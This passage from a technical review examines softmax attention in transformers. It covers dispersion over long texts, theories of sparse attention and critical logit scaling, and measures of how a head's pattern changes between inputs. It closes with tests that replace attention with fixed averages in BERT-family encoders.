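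How soon this matters depends on the range. Veličković and colleagues measured it on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and found that it averaged 5.69 across the heads of Google's Gemma 2B and 5.82 across those of Gemma 7B. With a range of 5.69, no key in a 4,000-token row can receive more than 7% of the attention, and it takes at least 118 keys to cover 90% of it. In a 512-token row, the same range would allow one key 37%. But the widest range in Gemma 7B was 32.74, and a head with that range could put 90% of its attention on a single key in a text of 18 trillion tokens, so the theorem has no practical effect on such a head.

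Normalization and training both limit the range of the logits. A logit can be large only if the vectors or the learned matrices are large, and most transformers normalize the vectors just before attention. Veličković and colleagues suggest that training keeps the matrices moderate in size. Noise in the training data makes extreme parameters less likely. The gradient that would push the other logits further down also nearly disappears once a head's attention is sharp.

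*SSA* (2025) describes a problem with large logits. When an input has a very large magnitude, attention collapses onto one token, whether or not that token is relevant to the task.

Veličković and colleagues trained a model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, but fell to 81.3% on 256 items, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384, and its attention became more even as the sets grew. Sharpening the softmax at test time, by scaling up the logits in rows with high entropy, raised accuracy on 1,024 items only to 57.7%. This dispersion may therefore explain only part of the failure. The top items in a larger set are also closer in value, so the head more often gives the highest logit to the wrong one, which sharpening cannot correct.

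### Why a "naturally sparse" row can be a spread-out one

Deng, Song and Yang (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Attention is Naturally Sparse with Gaussian Distributed Input*. They assume that the entries of the normalized token vectors are drawn from a standard normal distribution, and derive that the logits in a row are also normally distributed, with a variance $R$ that grows with the size of the learned matrices. They call a row $(\epsilon,k)$-sparse if at most $k$ of its weights exceed $\epsilon$. Their theorem states that a row is $(\epsilon,k)$-sparse with probability at least 0.9999 if $\epsilon$ is above a bound that depends on $R$, $k$ and the sequence length. They also state that a larger $R$ makes attention sparser. They concede that the normality assumption "does not hold strongly" for long sequences and large language models.

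Like any fixed threshold, this definition counts a row with evenly spread weights as sparse once the row is long enough. Deng and colleagues also bound the error from dropping the small weights in a row of $n$ keys by $(n-k)\epsilon$ times the largest entry of the value vectors. This bound is useful only if $\epsilon$ is far below $1/n$, because with $\epsilon$ near $1/n$ the dropped weights could hold almost all of the attention.

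The overlap with dispersion is clearest in a later version of the work, *How Sparse Attention Approximates Exact Attention?*, which Song, Xiong and Yang (2025) presented at a workshop. It assumes bounded inputs and defines $R$ as a measure of the size of the inputs and matrices. If $R$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$, then in a long enough row at most one weight exceeds any fixed $\epsilon$. Song, Xiong and Yang interpret this as attention focusing on only a few entries. But the proof shows that every weight is at most $1/n$ times a factor that grows more slowly than $n$, so all the weights, including the largest, go to zero as $n$ grows. This is the same behavior as dispersion, so the two theories mostly match on what happens to the weights and differ on whether to call it sparsity.

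The later version also proves that keeping the largest $n^C$ weights, for any constant $C$ between 0 and 1, makes the largest change in any single weight shrink to zero as the text grows. But if a head spreads its attention evenly over a million keys and a method keeps a thousand of them, no weight changes by more than 0.001 even though the method leaves out 99.9% of the attention. A small tail mass, meaning a small total weight left out, does limit the error in the head's output. *MoSAR* (2026) uses this condition in a similar lemma. It presents the condition as sufficient to justify sparse attention, and does not claim that natural language always meets it.

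A row of independent, normally distributed logits shows how both descriptions can seem right. With a standard deviation of 2, the approximate values are:

| Measure | 512 keys | 131,072 keys |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight divided by the median weight | 320 | 5,700 |
| Largest weight divided by the equal share | 43 | 770 |
| Largest weight | 8% | 0.6% |

On the longer text, the largest weight is a much larger multiple of a typical one, but a smaller share of the total. *Sliding Window Attention Training for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025) argues from the first comparison that softmax produces a "winner-takes-most" outcome. This doesn't follow if the standard deviation of the scores is fixed, because the number of keys then grows faster than the ratio of the largest weight to a typical one. For a few keys to hold most of the attention at any text length $L$, the standard deviation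 has to rise with length to at least about $\sqrt{2\ln L}$, which is 3.5 at 512 tokens and 4.9 at 131,072. The earlier estimate for a BERT head that gives half its attention to ten of 512 keys was about 2.1, well below the 3.5 needed at that length.

*Spark Transformer* (2025) found that the logits of its own trained model were close to normally distributed, and the roughly lognormal weights that Ji and colleagues found in BERT also suggest near-normal logits. But the logits over thousands of keys can look normal overall even when one sink has an exceptionally high logit and takes half of the attention.

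### How fast the logits have to grow with length

According to more recent theory, a model would have to scale up its logits on longer texts to prevent dispersion, by an amount that depends on how many keys have logits close to the largest one.

*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified layer in which the queries, keys and values are all the normalized token vectors. Each token has a similarity of 1 with itself and the same lower similarity $\rho$ with every other token. A factor $\beta$ multiplies all the similarities, so each token's logit with itself exceeds its logits with the other tokens by $\beta(1-\rho)$. In a text of $n$ tokens, the critical factor is $\beta=\ln n/(1-\rho)$, which makes this gap equal to $\ln n$ and gives the token itself about half of the attention. As the text gets longer, attention becomes even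 if $\beta$ is below the critical factor by a fixed proportion, and each token comes to attend only to itself if $\beta$ is above it by a fixed proportion.

This all-or-nothing behaviour comes from the symmetry of the model. When Chen and colleagues add a group of more similar tokens for each query, an intermediate state appears in which attention is sparse and depends on the content, because each query attends mainly to its group.

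The similarities in this model do not get closer together as the text grows. With independent normal logits, by contrast, a longer text brings the top few closer together, but fewer keys are near the top in the first place. Chen and colleagues show that the scale then needs to grow only as $\sqrt{\log n}$. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) instead places tokens at random in the directions around the query, in $d$ dimensions, and derives a scale that grows as $n^{2/(d-1)}$. The three assumptions lead to different requirements when a text grows from 512 to 131,072 tokens:

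| Assumption about the logits | Required scale grows as | Increase from 512 to 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed gap between the top key and all others | $\log n$ | 1.89 times |
| Independent normal draws | $\sqrt{\log n}$ | 1.37 times |
| Random directions in 64 dimensions | $n^{2/63}$ | 1.19 times |

Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, derive a rule that covers any row of logits. Let $N(t)$ be the number of keys whose logits are within $t$ of the largest, including the largest itself. The critical scale is

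$$\Lambda=\max_{t>0}\frac{\ln N(t)}{t}$$

The top key receives nearly all the attention weight when the factor that multiplies the logits is far above $\Lambda$, but not much more than the key with the next-highest logit when the factor is far below $\Lambda$.

For example, suppose a row has 1,000 keys, where two logits are 1 below the largest and the other 997 are 5 below it. The top three keys alone give $\ln 3/1\approx1.10$ and the full row gives $\ln 1000/5\approx1.38$, so the many distant keys determine the critical scale. At the original scale, the top key gets 12% of the attention and the 997 distant keys together get 79%. Multiplying all the logits by 3 raises the top key's share to 91%.

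Hayase and Karakida also measured how the critical scale grows in two trained models. In a GPT model with 124 million parameters and texts of up to 1,024 tokens, it grew roughly as $(\log n)^p$ with $p$ between 0.5 and 0.7, close to the prediction for normal logits. In Qwen-7B-Chat, on texts longer than its training length of 8,192 tokens, the exponent was about 2.3 with windows of 16,384 tokens and about 1.75 with windows of 32,768. None of the simple assumptions fits both models. The Qwen exponents are uncertain because they come from nine documents and four text lengths per window, but they roughly agree with a separate test in which exponents of 2.5 and 2.0 gave the best predictions.

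Some models already scale their logits with length. According to Chen and colleagues, Qwen and a method called SSMax multiply them by a factor proportional to $\log n$, and YaRN, a method for extending models to longer texts, uses its square. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, discusses the same remedies for what it calls "attention fading". Replacing softmax also works. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that entmax can keep all the attention on $k$ high-scoring keys at any length, as long as the gap to the other keys is large enough for entmax to give them zero weight. With softmax, the gap would have to grow with the logarithm of the length.

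All of this theory explains what softmax does with a given set of logits. Hayase and Karakida do not derive the logits from a model's architecture, data or training, and leave this as an open problem.

### Can one head produce any sparse pattern?

The DistilBERT figure suggested that the large weights move when the input changes. Likhosherstov and colleagues wanted to know how much freedom a head has to move them while its learned matrices stay fixed. Their theorem concerns target matrices with two properties:

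- No row or column has more than $k$ nonzero entries.
- Nonzero entries in the same row differ by at most a factor of $\gamma$.

The theorem states that one fixed pair of query and key matrices can approximate every such target, given a suitable input for each. Two numbers define the accuracy. An entry that should be zero has to be less than $\epsilon_1$ times any entry of its row that should not be, and the ratios between the nonzero entries have to be right to within a factor of $e^{\epsilon_2}$. The theorem requires the length $d$ of the query and key vectors to be at least

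$$\frac{32\,k^2}{\epsilon_2^2}\,\max\!\Big(\ln\frac{\gamma}{\epsilon_1}+\epsilon_2,\;1\Big)^2\big(2\ln L+\ln(L-1)+\ln2\big)$$

This grows only with the logarithm of the text's length if the other values are fixed. The result also holds for decoders if the target respects the causal mask.

The proof constructs the input in four steps:

1. Write down the logits that would produce the target. Positions that should be zero get a logit of 0, and the others get a logit of at least $\epsilon_2-\ln\epsilon_1$.
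2. Factor this $L\times L$ matrix with a singular value decomposition, so that each logit becomes the dot product of a query-like vector and a key-like vector, both with $L$ entries. The limit of $k$ nonzero entries per row and column keeps the query-like vectors short.
3. Compress both sets of vectors to $d/2$ entries with the same random projection. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection roughly preserves dot products, and the chance of a large error falls exponentially with $d$. The proof has to control about $L^3$ differences between logits, so $d$ needs to grow only with $\ln L$. If a projection fails, drawing new ones on the order of $L$ times is enough to find one that works.
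4. Store the compressed query in one half of each token's vector and the compressed key in the other half. The two learned matrices only have to read out the right halves, so they are the same for every target.

All the information about the pattern is thus in the input. The fixed matrices contribute nothing except the routing.

For one nonzero entry per row ($k=1$, $\gamma=1$), $\epsilon_1=0.15$, $\epsilon_2=1.41$ and $L=512$, the factors are about 16.1, 10.9 and 19.4, so the required $d$ is about 3,400. But the theorem also limits $d$ to $2L$, here 1,024, so it doesn't apply to this case. With the same accuracy, the two conditions on $d$ are compatible only from about 2,080 tokens, and the required $d$ is smaller than the number of tokens only from about 4,600. Allowing ten nonzero entries per row would multiply the required $d$ by at least 100.

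In simulations, Likhosherstov and colleagues needed far fewer dimensions than the bound requires. They tried 12 combinations of $k$, $\gamma$ and the accuracy limits, with lengths from 512 to 3,072 and five random targets at each length, and searched for the smallest $d$ at which the construction worked. For $k=1$, the smallest $d$ was always between 200 and 600. It grew with the logarithm of the length, as the theorem predicts. In the example above, the construction worked with 300 dimensions, a tenth of the bound.

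A DistilBERT head has only 64 dimensions, but this doesn't rule out such patterns. The construction needs many dimensions to keep the random errors small because it places the chosen key's logit only about 3.3 above the rest. Longer vectors can make up for fewer dimensions. Among 512 random directions in 64 dimensions, the two most similar have a cosine of about 0.5. If each token's key is one of these directions and the query is ten times the chosen token's direction, the chosen key has a logit of 10 and the others have at most about 5. The chosen key then gets about 95% of the attention on average. By this calculation, a 64-dimensional head can attend sharply to any one token per query in a 512-token text if its input can be chosen freely.

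The accuracy in the example is also weaker than it sounds. With $\epsilon_1=0.15$, each of the 511 entries that should be zero can have up to 15% of the chosen key's weight, so the chosen key could get as little as 1.3% of its row's total. With a typical logit gap of 3.3, it gets about 5%, which is also where the paper's images cap the entries. Guaranteeing it a weight of 0.9 would require an $\epsilon_1$ of about 1/4,600, equivalent to the gap of 8.4 from the first table, and would raise the bound to about 30,000 dimensions. Longer texts would require an even smaller $\epsilon_1$, so for a fixed share of the attention the bound grows with the cube of $\ln L$.

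The theorem also does not cover the most common sparse pattern in trained models. If all 512 tokens attend to the same sink, one column has 512 nonzero entries, which the limit on columns allows only if $k$ is 512. Likhosherstov and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions about the target may be restrictive.

The theorem shows that some fixed matrices let a head produce very different sparse patterns if we can choose the input vectors for each pattern. In a trained model, those vectors come from the text and the earlier layers, and all the heads in the layer share them. The theorem gives no reason to expect that training finds such matrices, or that ordinary sentences produce the inputs they would need.

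## How much does a head's pattern change from one input to another?

In principle, one head with fixed matrices can produce very different patterns. How far trained heads do so depends on what counts as a change, because attention can depend on the input in three ways:

- **Positional dependence:** the logit depends only on where the query and key are in the text, as in a head that always attends to the previous token.
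- **Token dependence:** the logit also depends on which two tokens are at those positions. A head that favours commas follows them wherever they appear. The other tokens matter only because the weights in a row have to add up to 1.
- **Context dependence:** the logit between the same two tokens at the same positions changes with the rest of the text. An induction head, for example, attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Whether a later "the" attends to "cat" then depends on whether the word before "cat" was also "the".

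First-layer attention can have only positional and token dependence, because no information has yet passed between tokens. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) splits it into a positional factor and a token factor. The sum that normalizes the weights still depends on every token in the text, but it hardly varies between texts if the tokens are drawn independently and the positional factor is spread over many keys. From the second layer on, all three kinds of dependence are possible.

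### Attention variability

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, introduced a score for how much a head's weights change between texts. For each pair of positions, they average the weight over all texts and measure how far the individual texts depart from that average:

$$V=\frac{\sum_x\sum_i\sum_{j\le i}\left|A_{ij}(x)-\bar A_{ij}\right|}{2\sum_x\sum_i\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}(x)}$$

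Here $A_{ij}(x)$ is the weight of query $i$ on key $j$ in text $x$, and $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average over texts. The 2 keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Suppose a row is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for one input and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for another. The average row is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), and each input's row differs from it by a total of 0.35 + 0.35 + 0 = 0.7. The variability is the sum of these differences, 1.4, divided by twice the total weight of the two rows, 2 × 2 = 4, which gives 0.35. Both rows contain the same three weights in a different order, so they are equally sparse by any measure.

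The score can't reach 1 in a row with few keys. If a row's weights add up to 1, half the sum of its departures from the average equals $1-\sum_j\min(A_j,\bar A_j)$. The smaller of two numbers between 0 and 1 is at least as large as their product, so averaging over the inputs gives

$$V\le 1-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bar A_j^2\le 1-\frac1m$$

for a row with $m$ keys. The last step holds because the squares of $m$ non-negative numbers that add up to 1 have a sum of at least $1/m$. A head reaches the limit if it puts all its attention on one key at a time and chooses every key equally often. With three keys the limit is 0.67. The number of inputs sets a similar limit, so two inputs can never give more than 0.5.

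In the original study, Vig and Belinkov used only the first ten tokens of each sentence. In a decoder, those ten rows have between one and ten keys, and their maximum possible scores average 0.71, so a head with a score of 0.6 would be close to the maximum.

That limit applies only to complete rows, but Vig and Belinkov removed the attention to the first token. The remaining weights in a row no longer add up to 1, so the score also picks up changes in how much attention the first token receives. For example, if the second token attends only to the first token in 99 texts and only to itself in one, removing the weights on the first token leaves the row with a single key but a variability of 0.99.

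### Change in the keys and change in sparsity

A head can move its attention to other keys or spread it more widely over the same ones, and variability combines both changes. Two further measures help to separate them.

One is the overlap between supports. If $S(x)$ contains the $k$ keys with the largest weights for input $x$, the overlap between two inputs is

$$\frac{|S(x)\cap S(y)|}{k}$$

*Long-Context Modeling with Dynamic Hierarchical Sparse Attention for Memory-Constrained LLM Inference* (2025) uses this formula to compare the keys a sparse method selects with the keys it should have selected. Two random selections of $k$ keys out of $m$ overlap by $k/m$ on average, so if each selection contains a tenth of the keys, an overlap of 0.1 is no better than chance.

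The other measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the averaged row minus the average entropy of the two rows:

$$D=H\!\left(\frac{A(x)+A(y)}{2}\right)-\frac{H(A(x))+H(A(y))}{2}$$

With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows with no attended key in common. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) used it to compare different heads of BERT, but it works equally well for comparing one head's rows on two inputs.

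These are the results for the example and two other pairs of rows:

| Rows for the two inputs | Effective number of keys | Overlap of the top key | Variability | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 1.9 and 1.9 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 3.0 and 3.0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 1.9 and 3.0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

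In the second pair the top key changes but the rows are nearly the same, so overlap alone would exaggerate the change. In the third pair the head favours the same key both times and only becomes less concentrated, but its variability of 0.20 could easily be mistaken for a change of target. A diffuse head also tends to have low variability whatever rule it follows, because it has no large weights to shift between keys.

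### Different texts have no matching positions

All these measures compare attention at matching positions, such as key 7 in one text and key 7 in another, although the two tokens may have nothing in common. Even a head that attends to the nearest comma therefore has high variability. A high score shows that a head's attention depends on more than position, but not whether it depends on the tokens or on their context.

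In encoders, differences in text length add to the problem. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each key 0.1 in a 10-token text and 0.033 in a 30-token text. If missing positions count as zero, each row that the two texts share has a variability of 0.33, even though the head's weights don't depend on the words. This may partly explain why an evenly dispersed head in CodeBERT, a model for program code, has a variability of 0.25 in *What Do They Capture?* (2022).

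One remedy is to match the words before comparing the matrices. Yamagiwa, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix*, did this to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of matching between word $i$ of one sentence and word $j$ of the other, they look for the matching that minimizes

$$\sum_{i,i'}\sum_{j,j'}\left|A_{ii'}-A'_{jj'}\right|^2P_{ij}P_{i'j'}$$

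where $A$ and $A'$ are the two attention matrices. In one example, Obama speaks to the media in the first sentence and the press greets the president in the second. Word meanings alone would match "Obama" with "president". The attention matrices match "Obama" with "press", since both are subjects. A small distance means that the head has nearly the same pattern in both sentences once the words are rearranged. The search always picks the most favourable matching, however, so unrelated matrices will also look more alike than they are, and a comparison with shuffled matrices would be needed as a baseline.

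Video models don't have this problem, because each position represents the same part of the picture and the same moment in every video of equal size. *Training-free and Adaptive Sparse Attention for Efficient Long Video Generation* describes a search for the best pattern for one prompt when only 10% of the entries are kept. That pattern captured less of the attention with other prompts or random seeds. For a given head and input, though, the best pattern stayed the same across the steps in which the model removes noise from the video.

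The cleanest test of context dependence in a language model is to change another word while keeping the query token, the key token and their positions fixed. In a decoder, that word has to come before the query.

### GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT

Vig and Belinkov computed variability for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia. They excluded attention to the first token, which made up 57% of the total. They used only the first ten tokens of each sentence so that every position had enough data, and reported that positional patterns looked the same later in the sentence.

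Many heads in the early layers had low scores, which suggests that their patterns depend on position. A head in the fifth layer that attends to the previous token had the lowest score, 0.004. It also matched grammar better than any other head, with 42% of its attention connecting grammatically related words. Neighbouring words in these sentences are related 42% of the time, so a head can appear to track grammar while using only position.

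The high scores in later layers show token dependence, context dependence or both. They may underrepresent context dependence, because the first ten tokens of a sentence, out of 27.7 on average, leave little room for repeated phrases and other long-range connections.

Yamagiwa and colleagues adapted the score to encoders by summing over all keys instead of only the earlier ones. They computed it for each layer on pairs of questions from Quora. Variability was high from the fifth of 12 layers onward in BERT, RoBERTa and SimCSE (a version of BERT trained to compare sentences), and from the third of six layers onward in DistilBERT. In both BERT and DistilBERT, the rise thus comes after the first third of the layers, as one would expect if the layers DistilBERT copied from BERT kept their roles.

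This is much better evidence about DistilBERT than the figure from 2021, because it covers every layer and many sentences. It supports the view that DistilBERT's attention changes with the input more than position alone would explain, at least from the third layer on. But a layer's score doesn't show whether all its heads vary or only some.

The scores may also be somewhat too high. Yamagiwa and colleagues removed special tokens and common function words from the sentences. If they did so before computing variability, a head that attends to the previous token would seem to vary across inputs, because the token before a content word is sometimes one they removed.

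### Positional patterns in newer models

Random text is a good test of positional dependence because it removes the meaning of the words and their usual combinations. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3-8B and Gemma-7B. They first used 500 long prompts, cut to 6,000 tokens, to find heads that give on average at least 10% of their attention to the token at one fixed distance, between zero and four tokens back, leaving out the first four positions because of attention sinks. Then they ran the models on 500 prompts of 6,000 random tokens.

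Most of these heads gave the same distance more than half as much attention as before, and the share was generally similar or higher. Their diagonal stripes therefore hardly depend on the text.

Cheng and colleagues also explain how the stripes arise. These models encode position by rotating parts of each query and key through angles that grow with the token's position. In the selected heads, the queries or the keys point in nearly the same direction for every token before this rotation. The logit then depends almost entirely on the distance $i-j$:

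$$\ell_{ij}\approx\sum_r a_r\cos\big(\theta_r(i-j)+\varphi_r\big)$$

The rotation speeds $\theta_r$ are fixed, and the amplitudes $a_r$ and phases $\varphi_r$ are nearly the same for all tokens. At certain distances, the peaks of several cosines coincide and produce a stripe.

The test shows that the stripe depends on position, but the stripe may be only part of the head's pattern. A head qualifies with 10% of its attention on the stripe, and the other 90% may well depend on the words.

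### Tokens or wider context?

To separate token dependence from context dependence, a head's attention has to be compared with what the tokens alone would predict. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, construct such a prediction. For each head, they compute $W_{st}$, the average attention that a query token $s$ gives to a key token $t$ in texts that contain both. For a new text in which each token occurs once, the predicted weight is

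$$\hat A_{st}=\frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t'}W_{st'}}$$

where the sum runs over the tokens in the text. Suppose "slept" gives on average 0.1 to "the", 0.3 to "cat" and 0.2 to itself. In "the cat slept", the predicted weights are 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33. They would be the same for "cat the slept", because the prediction ignores order.

Adler and colleagues then measure how far the direction of the head's actual output deviates from that of the output predicted from these weights and each token's average value vector. They track this deviation during the training of three Pythia decoders, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, for the 1,000 most frequent tokens.

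For about the first 100 training steps, the deviation stayed near its minimum, and using the predicted outputs in every head left the models' error almost unchanged. The deviation rose sharply from around step 128 and through steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form in these models. The timing was the same at all three model sizes. Attention also became more dependent on the token. A head's average attention varied between tokens by a factor of about 1.5 at the start of training and more than 20 by the end.

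The deviation can have causes other than context-dependent attention. The prediction ignores token order, so a head that always attends to the previous token also deviates from it, and Adler and colleagues found positional heads among those with large deviations. The output can also change because the value vectors contain information from the context, even if the weights are exactly as predicted. Still, the close match early in training shows that a language model's attention can at first depend on little more than which tokens are present. This stops being true as training continues.

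### Which keys, and how many?

For long texts, researchers have mostly compared whole attention maps or counted the keys needed for a given coverage. *VSPrefill* (Chen, 2026) presents a method for processing long prompts faster. Chen argues that both the choice of keys ("topology") and their number ("cardinality") have to adapt to the input.

The evidence on which keys get large weights consists of example attention maps from Qwen3-4B-Instruct on LongBench. When the prompt changes, the same head's large weights appear in different places. Chen concludes that the pattern is "strictly input-dependent", but a few maps can't establish that. They also can't separate dependence on the tokens from dependence on their context, because the prompts contain different words. Some of the structure is probably positional, since Chen also found stripes at fixed distances in several first-layer heads.

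The number of keys is easier to compare because it doesn't require matching positions. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *SparseBalance*, a system for training models on long texts, counted the blocks of keys needed to recover 90% of the attention in layer 27. A text of 26,000 tokens needed about 10 blocks, while two texts of 14,000 and 16,000 tokens needed about 36 and 50. The longest text needed the fewest blocks, so greater length cannot explain the higher counts. However, the comparison covers only three texts, and we cannot tell from the counts whether the particular tokens or their context made the difference.

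*DiffKV* (2024) also reports that the number of tokens needed for 95% coverage in Llama3-8B varied between Wikipedia articles for the same group of heads, although differences in article length may account for some of this. *AnchorAttention* (2025) controls for length by comparing two datasets with inputs of 128,000 tokens each, and still finds that the sparsity of heads in Llama-3.1-8B differs between them.

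Even so, one head can remain much more concentrated than another across different inputs. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) compares three retrieval heads, which fetch information from distant parts of a text. With a 64,000-token input, one head needed 21 tokens to reach 90% coverage and another needed 24,621. The first head also needed far fewer tokens than the others with inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. This suggests that a head's learned weights largely determine whether it is concentrated or diffuse, while the input changes how many tokens it needs.

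The type of pattern may be similarly stable. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the general pattern survived when the order of the input tokens changed, but its diagonal lines moved and changed in strength. *MInference 1.0* (2024), a method for processing long prompts faster, relies on this stability. It assigns each head a type of pattern in advance, such as vertical and diagonal lines, and for most types finds the exact positions separately for each input. According to *Sparse Attention Is Matrix Approximation, Not Choosing from a Bag of Values* (2026), MInference also fixes the number of keys in advance, whereas a later method, FlexPrefill, adapts both the type and the number to each input.

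In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) measured how active each head is in 67 models. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head adds to its output for that key, and computed each head's share of the model's total. The shares for one document had an average correlation of 0.95 with the same model's average shares over its other documents.

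We can infer little about sparsity or which keys a head attends to from this stability. Each row of attention weights adds up to 1, so any differences between heads' shares must come from the vector lengths. A head that mostly attends to a sink will have a small share whatever the text.

Maiorca and colleagues also summed attention across heads to see which parts of a document receive the most, after removing the average effect of position. A model's profile had a correlation of 0.87 with the other models' profiles for the same document, but only 0.02 with their profiles for a different one. The 0.02 is expected because positions in different texts don't match, and heads that merely favour certain tokens would produce it too. The 0.87 is more informative. It means the text largely determines where attention goes, even in models with different designs and training data.

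Averages over a document can also hide changes from one token to the next. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) tracked which heads fetch information at each step of text generation and found that the set changed considerably between steps. Switching off the heads that were active at a given step severely reduced performance, and other heads could not replace them.

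## Can one fixed pattern per head replace input-dependent attention?

A head's attention pattern can change a great deal between texts without the model depending on the change. Researchers test for this dependence with average replacement, in which they average the head's attention matrix over many texts, use that average for every input, and measure how much performance falls. The head's output still depends on the input, because the fixed weights multiply value vectors that the model computes from the current text.

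### How PAPA works

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, developed this test for encoders and called it PAPA, short for "probing analysis for PLMs' attention" (a PLM is a pretrained language model). It has four steps:

1. Run the pretrained model on a task's training texts, without using the labels, and average each head's attention matrix entry by entry, leaving out padding.
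2. Use this average instead of the head's own matrix for every input. For shorter texts, block the padding and rescale each row so that it adds up to 1.
3. Freeze the model and train a small classifier, called a probe, on the vectors that its layers produce. For tasks about a whole text, the probe learns a weighted average of the token vectors in each layer, joins these averages together and passes them through a two-layer network. For tasks that label single words, it uses the word's own vectors from all layers.
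4. Train another probe on the unmodified model and compare the scores.

Hassid and colleagues took the averages by position, so they also moved the final separator to the last position of every input, after any padding. Otherwise, a head that always attends to the separator would have its average weight spread over many positions, only because texts differ in length.

The average is the best fixed matrix in one specific sense. If $\bar A$ is the average of a head's matrices $A_1,\dots,A_N$ and $P$ is any fixed matrix, then

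$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\|A_n-P\|^2=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\|A_n-\bar A\|^2+\|\bar A-P\|^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The last term is zero only if $P$ equals $\bar A$, so no other fixed matrix has a smaller squared error. The first term on the right is the head's variance, the error that no fixed matrix can remove. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, use this argument to choose both the fixed pattern and the heads to replace.

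Even the best fixed matrix may not match the head's attention on any of the texts. Suppose a head puts all its attention on the only comma in a sentence, and the comma is the third token in half of the sentences and the fifth in the other half. The average attention matrix puts 0.5 on each of these positions, so half of the attention goes to the wrong token in every sentence.

### Six encoders on six tasks

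Hassid and colleagues tested the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a later encoder of the same family. Replacing the attention in every head with a fixed pattern lowered scores by an average of 8% relative to the original models. Replacing it in half of the heads caused little or no loss in almost all cases, and some scores rose slightly.

To choose which half of the heads to replace, they mixed each head's own matrix with the average, $\lambda A+(1-\lambda)\bar A$, and trained $\lambda$ together with the probe. They then discarded the mixtures and used $\bar A$ alone in the half of the heads where $\lambda$ was smallest. On MNLI, a task about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, choosing heads this way worked better than choosing them at random or by layer.

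The 8% average hides large differences between tasks. The table gives the scores of RoBERTa-base with all 144 heads replaced. In the identity-matrix control, each token attends only to itself, so no information passes between tokens. The last column shows how much of the difference between the identity matrix and the original attention the fixed averages preserve, calculated from the rounded scores:

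| Task | Original attention | Fixed averages | Identity matrix | Gain preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 63% |
| Same meaning or not (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Implication (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 40% |
| Names of people and places (NER) | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 92% |
| Parts of speech (POS) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |

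The CoLA score falls by about a third in Hassid and colleagues' table, although they write that no score fell by more than 20%. The part-of-speech tagging score does not fall, probably because neighbouring words usually determine a word's part of speech, and their relative positions are fixed. Judging grammar or implication more often requires comparing words whose positions vary.

RoBERTa-base loses an average of about 9% with fixed averages and about 29% in the identity control, where no information passes between tokens. Much of the score on these tasks therefore does not depend on attention, so a relative drop such as the 8% understates the effect of losing input-dependent attention.

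The specific averages matter too. When every head used the same simple pattern, with weights that decrease with distance, the score for recognizing names was 0.77 and the CoLA score was only 0.08. The choice of texts for computing the averages mattered much less. Averages from the MNLI texts worked about as well on the other five tasks as averages from each task's own texts.

Models with better original scores lost more when fixed averages replaced their attention. This trend rests on only six models, but the two RoBERTa models support it. With their own attention, RoBERTa-large scored higher than RoBERTa-base on five of the six tasks and tied on the sixth. With fixed averages, the large model was ahead only on CoLA, by 0.34 to 0.31. Most of its advantage on these tasks therefore came from input-dependent attention.

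### What the probe can hide

The probe could make fixed attention look better than it is. It learns from the modified model's vectors, so it can make up for some of the damage, for example by relying more on individual words. A good score on MRPC may also mean little. RoBERTa-base scores 0.80 even with all head outputs set to zero, and Hassid and colleagues note that some of the models with fixed attention barely beat always giving the most common answer.

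Other features of the test understate how well fixed attention can work. The frozen model cannot adapt to the fixed patterns, so each layer receives vectors unlike those it saw in training. There may also be better fixed matrices than the averages. When Hassid and colleagues trained the matrices along with the probe, starting from the averages, the MNLI score rose from 0.69 to 0.72 and the CoLA score from 0.31 to 0.34. The PAPA scores are therefore a lower limit on what a frozen encoder can achieve with fixed attention.

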